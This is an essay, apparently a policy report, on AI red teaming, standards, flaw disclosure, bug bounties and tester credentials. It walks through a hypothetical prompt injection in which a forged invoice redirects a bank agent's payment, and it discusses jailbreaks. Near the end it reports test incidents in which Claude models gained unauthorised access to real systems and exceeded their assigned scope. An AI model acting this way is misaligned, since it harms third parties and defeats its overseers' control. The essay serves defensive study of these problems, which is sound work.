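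Security teams are used to working from a threat model, which they update with evidence from real attacks. They concentrate on the weaknesses that the attacker in the model would probably use. Sinha and colleagues think AI researchers do this badly. They cite complaints that jailbreak researchers chase small gains in attack success rate and ignore whether an attacker could find the same material with a web search. If testers get the bank's chatbot to explain how card fraud works, they may have made it break a rule without giving a thief anything new. Getting it to reveal a stranger's balance would be more serious, because a thief couldn't find that with a web search.

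Sinha and colleagues also recommend dividing responsibility the way security teams and their clients do. The client sets the scope, says which attackers it worries about, offers reasonable legal protection to testers who act in good faith, and lets them publish their findings after a grace period. The testers advise on the rules, follow them, and report flaws in the agreed way. In AI, the leading companies' usage policies often gave good-faith researchers no protection, and researchers often skipped the usual steps for reporting a flaw.

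Security testers have better tools as well. Kali Linux and Metasploit each bundle many of them, which helps testers deal with easy flaws quickly. Sinha and colleagues found that AI red-teaming tools were largely research code, were often poorly maintained, and ignored much of the software around the model. They want shared tools that log every attempt so that another team can repeat it. Their criticism was a little too broad, since Microsoft's team was already using PyRIT heavily. Criminals can use shared tools too, but Sinha and colleagues think defenders gain more because they can fix flaws before release. That argument is weaker for AI models, because many of their flaws have no known fix.

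### The case against merging

Some people think AI differs in kind from ordinary software, and want separate centres to coordinate reports of AI flaws and separate schemes to reward the people who report them. Sinha and colleagues also cite a blog post by TrojAI, an AI security company, for the worry that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on AI red teaming while AI is changing so fast. TrojAI has an interest in buyers seeing AI security as a separate specialism, and established security firms have the opposite interest.

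Sinha and colleagues themselves provide much of the material for a better argument for this view. They point out that a common software flaw comes from an isolated mistake, such as a wrongly set permission, whereas an AI model can fail in ways that nobody predicted and that examining the model often won't explain. This makes Weissman's generalisation stage difficult, because testers who can't find the cause of a chatbot's bad answer can only guess which other requests would produce it. A procedure copied from security might lead them to record one sentence as the flaw, block it and move on.

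Sinha and colleagues reply that security teams already deal with some flaws that nobody can remove, and with programs whose code they can't read. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to separate AI red teaming from cybersecurity completely, but it doesn't show that security's existing procedures are the right place to start.

Researchers who study technology's social effects have a different objection. According to Digital Government Hub, *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, by the research institute Data & Society, calls for public involvement, attention to power imbalances, and critical thinking that goes beyond technical stress tests. Security testers can usually start from a rule about who may see or change something, but for many of the harms a chatbot can cause, no such rule exists until somebody decides what counts as harm. If the developer alone decides, even an excellent red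 team will only find out whether the product meets the developer's own standards.

Sinha and colleagues partly answer this objection. They acknowledge that security red teams have mostly looked for harm to organisations, and they recommend consulting psychologists or sociologists about psychological and social harm. They also recommend limiting testers' exposure to disturbing material and offering them help afterwards. But an adviser who answers a security team's questions has much less influence than one who helps choose them. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) describes how Microsoft has also sought outside help, through an alliance with universities and regional experts to identify new risks.

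### A forged invoice and a customer in debt

Suppose the bank turns its chatbot into an agent that can pay bills. A customer asks it to pay an invoice in which a thief has hidden an instruction to send the money elsewhere. This is a prompt injection, and security testers are well equipped to analyse it. The thief wants money and can send documents, but has no access to the bank's computers. The testers can follow the invoice from the customer's inbox to the payment system and look for places to stop the attack. They might advise the bank to pay only accounts that the customer has approved outside the chat, so that the thief gets no money even if the model is fooled.

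The testers would need AI specialists too. Someone who plants one instruction and records a pass when the agent ignores it has learned little, because another wording or another try may work. Social researchers have less to add here, though they might ask whether customers would approve any account the agent suggested.

Now suppose a customer in debt writes to the chatbot every night for a month, sounding more hopeless each time, and the chatbot, which is warm and agreeable, starts agreeing that nothing will improve. CISA notes that NIST defines security as resistance to intentional, unauthorised acts, and safety as not endangering life, health, property or the environment. By those definitions, the invoice is a security problem, while this conversation, in which nobody has attacked anything, is a safety problem.

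CISA could fairly reply that software engineers deal with safety too, but it was obvious that the Therac-25 radiation machine should not have killed patients. Here the testers must decide when sympathy becomes encouragement, and when the chatbot should suggest a crisis line or hand over to a person. Psychologists and people who have been in serious debt know more about this than penetration testers do. An attacker profile is little help when the person typing is the one at risk. People who want a separate AI discipline are right not to treat this conversation as a break-in, but expertise in language models doesn't teach anyone to recognise despair either.

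Involving the people affected won't settle how the chatbot should respond. One former debtor may want it to listen, another may want it to fetch a human immediately, and a psychologist may disagree with both. Someone at the bank has to choose and take responsibility. After that, the habits of a good security team become useful again. The testers need to record the whole conversation and the model version, repeat the conversation enough times to see how often it goes wrong, and check that the fix works.

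One red team could therefore handle both cases, as long as its security specialists don't decide alone what counts as a failure. Two invented examples are weak evidence for that view, but the published arguments also lack strong evidence, because neither CISA nor Sinha and colleagues compare a merged team with separate teams on the same product.

### What the standards fix

A standard for red teaming could set the vocabulary, the process, the contents of the report, or a pass mark for the product. ISO and IEC, two international standards bodies, are jointly writing a standard for red teaming, TS 42119-7, which they registered as a project on 15 April 2025 (ISO/IEC, 2025). It will define terms and give guidance on choosing attacks, planning and running tests, and reporting the findings, for every type of AI system. According to *ETRI Leads International Standards for AI Safety and Trustworthiness*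 in The Asia Business Daily, ETRI, a South Korean research institute, proposed the document and is editing it. In August 2026 the project was still an "approved work item", an early stage at which the committee has agreed to write the document.

The project belongs to a joint group from ISO/IEC's subcommittees on AI and on software engineering, according to its page at the German standards body DIN, *Artificial intelligence* (2025). The cybersecurity subcommittee has no formal role. The guidance will follow existing software testing standards where they fit. ISO (2025) has already published an overview of AI testing, TS 42119-2, which takes the same approach. This is close to CISA's position, except that software testers have more say than security specialists.

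Singapore has proposed a companion document, TS 42119-8, on testing generative AI systems that take in and produce text. The ISO/IEC vote on starting the project closed in June 2025, and DIN dates the project's start to that September. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), a press release from the government agencies IMDA and EnterpriseSG, still presented it as a new proposal in April 2026 and said it would make results more reproducible and comparable. ISO reports that a working group has prepared a draft, but lists the project at the same early stage as 42119-7.

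BSI, the British standards body, invited comments on the proposal on its page *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*. The proposal limits red teaming to attacks made through prompts and leaves out wider penetration testing. It would therefore cover the conversation with the customer in debt, but only part of the invoice attack, because a payment isn't text. It also deliberately omits numbers such as a minimum number of prompts. That makes comparable results hard to achieve, because two laboratories could both follow the document but make very different numbers of attempts. They would at least have to state how many they made.

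ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), or EN 304 223, has roughly the opposite coverage. ETSI, a European standards body, treats AI security as a subset of cybersecurity, although it called AI a distinct challenge in its press release (ETSI, 2026). The standard covers threats such as the thief's hidden instruction, but not the case of the customer in debt. It requires developers to test every system they release, and requires a company that deploys one, such as the bank, to test it before use. It recommends independent testers but does not require them, and never mentions red teaming. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it.

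ETSI requires only that testing take place as part of a security assessment, so a developer could meet the requirement with a poor test. Another provision requires systems to withstand adversarial attacks but doesn't specify how well. ETSI also accepts that AI systems will remain riskier even with controls. A separate document, TS 104 216, explains how to assess whether a system complies.

Other organisations offer more practical guides for testers. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes free advice on software security, produced its first guide to AI red teaming in January 2025 (OWASP, 2025). Its *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) followed in October 2026 and has eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, mapping the possible points of attack, exploitation, persistence, assessing the impact, reporting and repair. In penetration testing, persistence means keeping access after a break-in.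 These phases suit the invoice attack well, but it is hard to see what reconnaissance or persistence would mean for the customer in debt. OWASP also offers criteria for choosing a company or tool to do the testing.

The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) has three stages, in which the team first prepares, then plans and conducts the attacks, and finally reports and develops improvements. Version 1.10, from March 2025, also includes a worked example in which the institute red-teamed a system that looks up documents before it answers. The example explains each step and includes samples of the paperwork. Examples like these could have helped the evaluators who struggled to interpret the Orange Book. South Korea has also issued guidelines on AI red teaming, according to MLex's *South Korea issues guidelines on AI-related cyber threats, red-teaming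 practices*.

NIST mainly provides terminology for others to use. It has published the glossary that CISA quotes and a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that ETSI lists as a useful reference. Its general framework for managing AI risks is voluntary.

| Document | Status | Vocabulary | Process | Reporting | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | early development | planned | planned | planned | not in its scope |
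| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | early development, with a working draft | planned | planned, for text systems | planned | no numbers, according to the proposal |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | published December 2025 | defines AI security terms | says when to test, but not how | recommends sharing findings with companies that deploy the system | none for test results |
| NIST's glossary and taxonomy | published | yes | no | no | no |
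| OWASP's manual | version 1.0, October 2026 | in a separate glossary | eight phases | one of the phases | none: it is guidance |
| Japan's guide | version 1.10, March 2025 | yes | three stages | yes, with samples | none: it is guidance |

### Too early or too late?

The proposers of 42119-8 want a standard now because testing methods are fragmented and developers are asking for consistency. The bank has the same problem if two firms send it reports that it can't compare. Sinha and colleagues warn that insecure designs can become entrenched. Engineers know that the protocol that directs traffic between networks on the internet is insecure, but they can't replace it because so much depends on it. AI developers still have a chance to settle on secure designs before this happens.

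An early standard can also become entrenched. The proposal for 42119-8 limited red teaming to prompts because governments and companies mostly work that way today. That is a weak reason when the aim is to improve practice, and Microsoft had already found weaknesses in the software around its models. The restriction to text could also become outdated quickly. In July 2026 the Japan AI Safety Institute had to expand its companion guide on safety evaluation because AI agents had become so common. References can be out of date before a document is published. In December 2025 ETSI was still referring readers to the 2023 trial version of OpenAI's safety framework, although OpenAI had issued a new version earlier that year.

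Standards for vocabulary and reporting carry the least risk. Reports could be required to state the model's version, the testers' time and knowledge, the number of tries and the judge's error rates. These requirements would still be useful after every current attack had stopped working, and they would make it obvious when someone was comparing the best of many tries with a single try. Detailed instructions for attacks will go out of date much faster. A pass mark would be worse still, because a developer could reach it by hiring weaker testers or giving them less time.

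Committees could also try out a draft before publishing it, as NACA did with Warner's requirements for aircraft handling. ISO could give a draft to two teams that have never met, ask both to test the same chatbot, and compare what they did. This would show whether people can follow the method, though not whether it finds the flaws that matter most.

Another safeguard is to publish guidance that everyone expects to change. An international network of government AI testing institutes has ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union. The network completed its first best-practice document in July 2026 and discussed unsolved problems in testing agents at the same time, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

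The field will get other standards while it waits for ISO. 42119-7 was still at an early stage at least sixteen months after it was registered, while OWASP went from a first guide to a full manual in 21 months. Buyers who need something to put in a contract may adopt OWASP's eight phases simply because they are available, even if no one has checked that two teams following them would run the same test.

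## Can AI flaws be reported and shared as software flaws are?

OWASP's manual ends with reporting and repair, but if only the client reads the report, nobody else whose system has the same flaw learns about it. People in software security spent decades working out how to share such findings.

In the 1990s, people who reported flaws to software companies often got no answer. Some began publishing everything they knew, including working attack code, on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. They argued that customers deserved a warning and that vendors fixed flaws only when embarrassed. Vendors replied that this "full disclosure" armed criminals before customers could protect themselves.

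Most of the field settled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to whoever can fix it and publishes after an agreed time, often 90 days. The deadline keeps some of the pressure that full disclosure put on vendors. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that outsiders' disclosures greatly sped up companies' repairs.

People also needed common names for flaws. If a scanner and a vendor used different names for the same flaw, a customer couldn't tell whether the vendor's fix was for the flaw the scanner had found. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list has given individual flaws their own numbers since 1999, according to CPO Magazine's *CVE Program Gets Stay of Execution With Last-Minute Contract Extension for MITRE* (2025). MITRE, an American non-profit, runs the list with government money.

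The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) and the Common Vulnerability Scoring System followed in the mid-2000s. CWE lists the types of mistake that lead to the individual flaws identified by CVE numbers. The scoring system rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on how an attacker could reach it, what access the attack needs and how much harm it could do. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for valid reports.

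### One flaw, from private report to public entry

curl is a free program that transfers data over the internet, and its developers estimate that the world has about thirty billion copies. On 30 September 2023 they received a private report of a serious flaw in how curl uses a certain kind of proxy, a computer that makes connections on a user's behalf.

The proxy accepted website names of up to 255 characters. curl was supposed to look up longer names itself, but if the proxy responded slowly, curl could fail to do this and instead copy the long name into a space too small for it. The excess would overwrite other data in memory, which might let an attacker take control. This was the same kind of error as Weissman's nine-character name in a space for eight, but more dangerous.

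In *The pressure* (daniel.haxx.se), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, describes how the team handles such reports. It checks the claim, assesses its severity, writes a fix, works out when the flaw entered the code and writes a public advisory. In this case the flaw dated from early 2020. On 3 October the team privately warned the organisations that package curl for Linux, and on 11 October it released the fixed version and the advisory together.

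The public entry, CVE-2023-38545, gives the affected versions, 7.69.0 to 8.3.0, and the type of mistake, CWE-122. Anyone can use the version numbers to check whether their copy of curl is affected, without understanding proxies. NIST's National Vulnerability Database usually added details such as a severity score to CVE entries, but curl's developers discourage people from using these scores for its flaws. A single score can't show that the same flaw may matter far more in a bank's server than in a printer.

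### More reports than people can handle

CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to The Hacker News (2026). NIST, which adds details to the entries, fell behind in early 2024 and never caught up. NIST's Harold Booth says of the growing number of reports that "our ability to keep up is just not there" (Infosecurity Magazine, *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities*). Since 15 April 2026, NIST has automatically added details only to flaws that meet its priority criteria, such as those attackers are known to be exploiting. It moved its backlog of entries from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

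The CVE list itself nearly lost its funding. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its government contract would lapse the next day, and CISA extended it late that night (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). The Record put the contract at $57.8 million and the extension at 11 months. Krebs on Security (2025) quotes a MITRE statement that the extension also covered CWE. An officer of the new CVE Foundation said the system was "too important to be vulnerable itself" (Security Boulevard, *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program*, 2025). CISA and MITRE have since renegotiated the contract to remove the looming expiry date, and Brumfield, in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reports that the programme now seems to have a protected place in CISA's budget. The programme is used worldwide but still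 depends on one government.

curl's developers had a different problem. Their bounty, which began in 2019, paid out just over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws, which was a bargain. In earlier years, more than 15% of reports had turned out to be real. In 2025 the figure fell below 5%, largely because people were submitting plausible nonsense written by AI. LWN describes how Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they soon stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, who could open new accounts, and shamed them publicly, which helped only a little. The bounty ended in January 2026.

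From about March, the reports curl received became detailed and mostly competent, probably because the AI tools had improved. By the middle of the year, more than one arrived each day, four to five times the rate in 2024. Halfway through a single release cycle, the team had confirmed twelve flaws, a record for the project, though none was severe. Good reports took even more of the developers' time than the nonsense had, because each real flaw needs a repair and an advisory. Stenberg was considering cutting his hours to get some rest.

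curl was unusual, at least during the flood of nonsense. Other open-source projects with bounties, such as Ruby and Node, saw no meaningful increase in reports. But anyone planning a shared list of AI flaws should expect the same problem, since an automated red team can produce thousands of successful attacks overnight and somebody has to decide which ones are new.

### Flaws with no patch and no version

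The curl entry is useful because it tells people which versions have the flaw and which version to install instead. For many AI flaws, neither piece of information exists. In over a decade of work, researchers have found no general fix for adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that a program misidentifies them. A developer can also change a model on its own servers without telling anyone, so users may not know which version they are using. Longpre and Zhu's team add that outsiders may be unable to reproduce a flaw after the developer has dealt with it.

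Sinha and colleagues compare unpatchable AI flaws to Spectre, a family of flaws in modern processors. These processors save time by guessing what a program will do next, and the guessing can leak secrets. Nobody can remove the whole family without giving up much of the speed that guessing provides, so the industry blocks the attacks it knows about, makes others harder and adds further layers of defence. Sinha and colleagues propose recording each unpatchable AI weakness as a class, like a CWE entry, and each attack on a particular system as an instance, like a CVE entry.

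In the forged invoice example from the previous section, suppose the bank's testers find that a hidden instruction can redirect a payment.

| Field | curl's flaw | The bank's flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Class | writing past the end of a reserved piece of memory | obeying an instruction hidden in a document |
| Affected system | versions 7.69.0 to 8.3.0 | the agent as it ran on the day of the test, with its model, settings and tools |
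| How to reproduce it | a slow proxy and an overlong name | the forged invoice, which worked in 15 of 50 tries |
| Repair | install version 8.4.0 | none for the model, but new payees now need approval outside the chat |
| Who else should check | anyone whose product contains curl | anyone whose agent reads documents and can spend money |

I think this would work for the invoice, mainly because the bank could fix something outside the model. It is harder to say what would count as one jailbreak. CVE generally gives separate numbers to flaws that a vendor could fix separately. If ten wordings of a request get past a chatbot's safeguards and no fix exists for any of them, there is no obvious reason to count ten flaws rather than one. Recording each wording would soon fill the list with near-duplicates, but developers would learn nothing new from a single entry for the whole class.

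Even a well-described flaw can return. Sinha and colleagues mention an attack that made a chatbot reproduce text from its training data. The researchers who found the attack told OpenAI, which patched the flaw, but Google later released models with the same flaw. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. Several of the researchers worked at Google, however, so a lack of information does not fully explain what happened. A shared list of flaws helps only if someone has the job of testing new models against it.

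### What developers count as a flaw

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. They found that 36% had no public way to report a flaw, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws. Woolslayer points out in *Europe's New AI Security Standard* that ETSI's security standard now requires companies to publish a disclosure policy. However, a company can publish one and still refuse most reports about its model.

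The policies that did mention AI were much more welcoming to flaws that resemble ordinary security problems.

| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (made-up answers) | 1 | 6 |

Companies gave several reasons for excluding jailbreaks and bad answers from their bounty programmes. Google said that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and that preventing all jailbreaks might be impossible. Meta cited behaviour that testers cannot consistently reproduce, and OpenAI cited problems that it cannot fix directly. These are sensible reasons not to pay bounties, since paying for every jailbreak could be too expensive, but they are weaker reasons for keeping no record, because other developers would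 still benefit from knowing what failed.

Some companies have since widened their programmes. OpenAI's older security bounty had rewarded 409 reports since April 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a public bounty for safety problems that are not conventional security flaws, including prompt injections that hijack an agent. To qualify, an injection must work at least half the time. This rule excludes flukes, but also attacks that work one time in ten. If each attempt is independent, a thief who sent twenty invoices carrying such an attack would have an 88% chance of getting at least one payment.

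That bounty still excludes ordinary jailbreaks. OpenAI runs a separate private programme for universal jailbreaks of its biological safeguards, and has raised the top reward from $25,000 to $50,000. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also targets universal jailbreaks. Paying only for general methods avoids the counting problem, because one general method is more useful to a developer than many variations on it.

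### Protecting the testers

Developers may treat outside testers as attackers, a risk the bank's hired red team doesn't face. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues reported that, to their knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. One artist, who showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted work, repeatedly lost access and was never told why. Testers could also be sued under American laws against hacking and bypassing copyright protection.

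The paper proposes that companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue anyone who tests in good faith, reports promptly, respects other people's privacy and keeps dangerous details confidential for an agreed time. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend these testers' accounts either. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or an independent appeals process could restore accounts that the company had wrongly closed. Over 350 AI researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea, according to Stanford HAI.

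Criminals could claim to be researchers to gain protection. Longpre and Kapoor's team answer that protection depends on what people did, so someone who kept a flaw secret or used it to steal would not qualify. That test works well for lawsuits, which come afterwards, but less well for suspensions, because a company that sees someone extracting instructions for a biological weapon has to act before it knows what they will do next. For the most dangerous subjects, approving researchers in advance is a better answer, even though it leaves out people without the right connections.

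The paper also objects to companies deciding at their "sole discretion" who had acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did in 2024. Researchers can't rely on a promise of protection that the company can withdraw whenever a finding embarrasses it.

After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety, though the protection's exact scope remained unclear. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs bounty programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for AI research. Companies that adopt it promise to refrain from suing researchers, waive some of their terms of service, and support researchers whom third parties sue over authorised work. These promises can cover only systems the companies own or control. The US Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not prosecute good-faith security research, but HackerOne's chief legal officer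 told CyberScoop that this did not necessarily cover all AI research (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research*).

It is unclear how many companies have adopted HackerOne's new standard for protecting AI research. Anthropic (2026) closed its disclosure programme in May and moved reports to its bug bounty. The closed programme was listed as having HackerOne's older protection for security research, but the entry for the AI version was blank. That is little evidence of whether the bug bounty has the AI protection.

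### One report for many developers

A tester who finds a jailbreak that works on four companies' models may have to fill in four different forms. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* and found that the forms had 7 to 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports. They also found little sign that developers passed reports on to competitors, even when a competitor's model probably had the same flaw.

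Their alternative, which follows a 2025 proposal also led by Longpre, is an online form for reporting any kind of AI flaw. People first state whether the flaw has already hurt someone, whether a malicious person could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Even possessing such material as evidence may be a crime, so the form directs anyone reporting it to the proper authorities. Everyone else answers between six and about thirty questions. The form then produces a machine-readable report that they can download or send to any number of developers, databases and security agencies at once.

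The researchers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and several organisations agreed to receive reports. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs. The form could easily make the curl problem worse, because a bad report could now waste the time of ten companies instead of one.

The system does not store reports centrally because a collection of unrepaired flaws would be very useful to criminals. The form alone therefore can't provide a shared record of flaws, so the databases that receive the reports have to do so. Developers may also worry about trade secrets. This is a weak objection to reports from outsiders, because they can describe only what they saw. It is more serious for a developer's own findings, which might reveal how its safeguards work, but the developer could still publish the class of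 flaw and how often the attack succeeded.

Disagreement about harm is harder to deal with. *FLARE-AI* defines a flaw as something that allows a system to violate an explicit or implicit policy, so a joke could be a flaw in one company's chatbot and acceptable in another's. At the second DEF CON event, organisers gave testers a statement of what the model was meant to do, asked for statistical evidence that it did otherwise, and had an independent panel settle disputes. A shared record could similarly separate behaviour from judgement by describing the joke and how often the chatbot made it, then letting each developer add whether it considered this a failure and why.

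### Who reports, who investigates and what the public learns

Incident databases record harm after it happens. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from journalists, users and researchers, and editors review each one. Piao and colleagues extracted 1,130 incidents from it, up to the end of 2024. Most concerned harmful content, while companies' policies concentrated on technical flaws. If the bank's chatbot encouraged an indebted customer to despair, many bounty programmes would reject the report, and the incident would probably reach the database only if the family went public.

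| | Who reports | Who investigates | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flaw | researchers, users or the vendor's staff | the vendor, sometimes with help from a coordinator | the flaw and the affected versions, usually once a repair exists |
| Aviation near miss | pilots, controllers, cabin crew and mechanics, in confidence | NASA analyses the reports | the lessons, without names |
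| Aviation accident | usually the airline or the authorities | an independent board such as the NTSB | the probable cause and recommendations |
| AI flaw sent to a developer | outside testers and users | the developer | often nothing |
| AI Incident Database | journalists, users and researchers | editors review what people send | a description of the incident |

Governments have begun to require reports as well. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, and to carry out their own investigations. A law that California passed in 2025 also gave developers of the most powerful models 15 days to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. It let members of the public report too, and called for anonymised annual summaries from 2027. Officials can learn through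 both laws about events that a company would rather hide, but neither law created a body like the NTSB to investigate incidents and publish its findings.

They also cover too few near misses, which aviation learns from. Pilots tell NASA about mistakes that hurt nobody. An engineer at the bank might similarly notice that the agent had almost paid a forged invoice, and that only a colleague's last-minute check had stopped it. No journalist would hear about this, and it might not be serious enough for the law to require a report. The bank might learn from it, but other banks with similar agents would not.

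HackerOne's safe harbour would not help this engineer, because it protects outside testers from the company whose product they test. Like NASA's scheme, an AI scheme would need a recipient with no power to punish the reporter, and that recipient should also have no product to defend. Employers would have to promise not to punish staff for using the scheme. The scheme would need enough people to read the reports, and CVE's experience suggests this would be the easiest part to underfund.

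## Do AI red teamers need qualifications and independence?

Shared records of flaws depend on people who can recognise a flaw and are free to report it. If a red team tells the bank that it found nothing serious, the bank needs to know whether the testers were skilled enough to find a serious flaw, and whether anyone could have stopped them from reporting one. The testers' qualifications are one kind of evidence of their skill, and the bank has more reason to expect candour if they are independent.

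### When a credential helps

The US National Research Council's *Professionalizing the Nation's Cybersecurity Workforce?* (2013) concluded that cybersecurity was changing too quickly for the rigidity that professional status usually brings. It called professionalisation "not a proxy for 'better'" and recommended it only for occupations that met two conditions.

One condition was that the occupation had become stable, with at least some of the following features: a common body of knowledge, clear boundaries with other jobs, career ladders and agreed ethical standards. The other was credible evidence of a problem with the workforce, such as poor skills or a lack of accountability, and a good argument that the proposed credential would fix it.

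Even then, the benefits had to outweigh the drawbacks. The National Academies' *Conclusions, Recommendation, and Criteria for Professionalization of Cybersecurity*, the final chapter of the committee's report, discusses both. A credential can attract people by making a career easier to understand, but the time and money it takes will keep others out. Employers learn something about applicants from it, but those who rely on it too much will turn away good people, because some of the most effective security workers are self-taught. Agreeing on what to examine also takes time, and by then the exam may be out of date. People who pass it may also stop learning.

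The committee thought credentials were most useful to employers who can't judge applicants themselves, such as small organisations without a security expert. The bank is in this position when it hires AI red teamers, even if its ordinary security staff are excellent.

Digital forensics for use in court was the only kind of security work with a widely accepted case for professionalising at the time. Law and procedure define that job narrowly, but two government agencies still had opposite policies on certification, according to the National Academies' *Approaches to Professionalization*. One wanted all its experts certified so that courts would believe them. The other discouraged certification because a capable expert might fail an exam and a lawyer could bring up the failure at trial.

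The committee thought it was too early to require a licence for cybersecurity work in general, because security engineers still had no methods as reliable as those used to build bridges. FedTech (2014), by contrast, argued against waiting for the field to stabilise, and urged organisations facing higher risks to hire people who had already succeeded in the role. It also called for more rigorous credentials based on what good workers actually do.

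AI red teaming does badly on the committee's first condition because people still disagree about what the work includes. The evidence for the second condition is better. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests, all built by the same outside partner, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet.

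The UK AI Security Institute had a similar problem with a different cause. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network, and deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer leaves internet access on by default.

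These incidents suggest that testers lacked an important skill, though Anthropic has an interest in drawing attention to its testers' mistakes because its own models did the damage. Whether a credential would supply that skill depends on what the exam covers, since someone can be very good at breaking into computers without ever having had to keep an AI agent inside a test. The institute's practice was also an expert organisation's decision, so better rules of engagement might have helped more than better-qualified individuals.

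### How penetration testers are examined

In penetration testing, practical exams address the worry that a qualification may not show practical skill. The best known is the OSCP, from the training company OffSec. Candidates have almost 24 hours to attack machines on a practice network while a supervisor watches remotely, then another 24 hours to write a report, so they can't pass by memorising definitions. But they know that the examiners have left a way in, whereas a tester working for a client has to decide when to stop looking for a way in that may not exist.

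The OSCP also shows how a credential can become outdated. The National Academies distinguish certificates, which generally last for life, from certifications, which expire and which the issuing body can withdraw. The original OSCP never expires. In 2024 OffSec introduced a second version, the OSCP+, which lapses after three years unless the holder renews it.

Other schemes assess firms. CREST, an industry body that began in Britain, examines individual testers and also accredits companies, which must show that their methods are sound and that they protect their clients' data. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre runs CHECK, which approves firms to test government systems and critical infrastructure. A CHECK test needs a team leader with an approved qualification, so a firm can't send only beginners.

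It is less clear how well any of these credentials predict who will find the most flaws. At the 2013 committee's workshops, some people said that certification had advanced their careers, while a few said they sometimes left it off their CVs because employers in their part of the field thought less of them for it. Neither account shows how well certified people do the work.

Lin and colleagues' experiment on the university network suggests how to find out whether testers with a credential perform better. Researchers could give many testers the same system and the same hours, then compare those who hold a credential with those who don't. They would need far more testers than the ten in that experiment. If OSCP holders found twice as many flaws, a bank could sensibly prefer them, even if they were already better before they took the course. But a government that wanted to make the exam compulsory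 would need to know whether preparing for it had improved them.

### What the AI credentials test

Several organisations now offer or plan credentials in AI security, but the names are a poor guide to what they cover.

| Credential | Who can hold it | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| CompTIA SecAI+ | individuals | basic AI concepts, protecting AI systems, using AI in security work, and governance |
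| ISC2's planned certification | individuals, usually with four years' experience | six areas of AI security, one of which combines threats, testing and managing a system over its life |
| 24-hour practical exams | individuals | attacks on AI systems in a practice environment |
| CREST's AI-Enabled Penetration Testing accreditation | firms | how responsibly they use AI in their penetration tests |

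CREST's scheme is the easiest to misunderstand because it accredits firms that use AI in penetration tests, but does not assess whether they can test an AI system. It opened in July 2026 as an optional addition to CREST's existing accreditation for penetration testing firms (Poireault, 2026, *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*), and ten firms had it by early September (Poireault, 2026, *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*). The accreditation shows only that a firm governs its own use of AI properly. That matters to a bank if the firm is going to run an AI agent on its network, but the bank could easily mistake the accreditation for evidence that the firm is qualified to attack its chatbot.

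The scheme does come under CREST's complaints and discipline process, so dissatisfied clients can complain about an accredited firm and CREST can discipline it. An AI red-teaming credential would need a similar process.

ISC2, the non-profit behind the widely held CISSP security certification, is designing its exam more slowly. *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (Poireault, 2026) describes surveys of 10,000 professionals about their work, followed by a pilot exam in December 2026 for which ISC2 sought 3,000 volunteers. ISC2 wants to learn whether the exam measures competence "reliably, fairly and defensibly". A pilot can reveal confusing questions and show whether scores are consistent, but ISC2 would also have to track how test-takers perform at work to show that high scorers are better at protecting AI systems.

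ISC2's entry rules favour security experience over AI experience. Candidates need four years of paid work in cybersecurity or AI, including two in cybersecurity and one in at least two of the exam's six areas. An active CISSP can replace all of this, so an experienced security manager who has never worked on AI could qualify by passing the exam. An AI researcher who has spent ten years studying why models fail would not qualify without two years of cybersecurity work.

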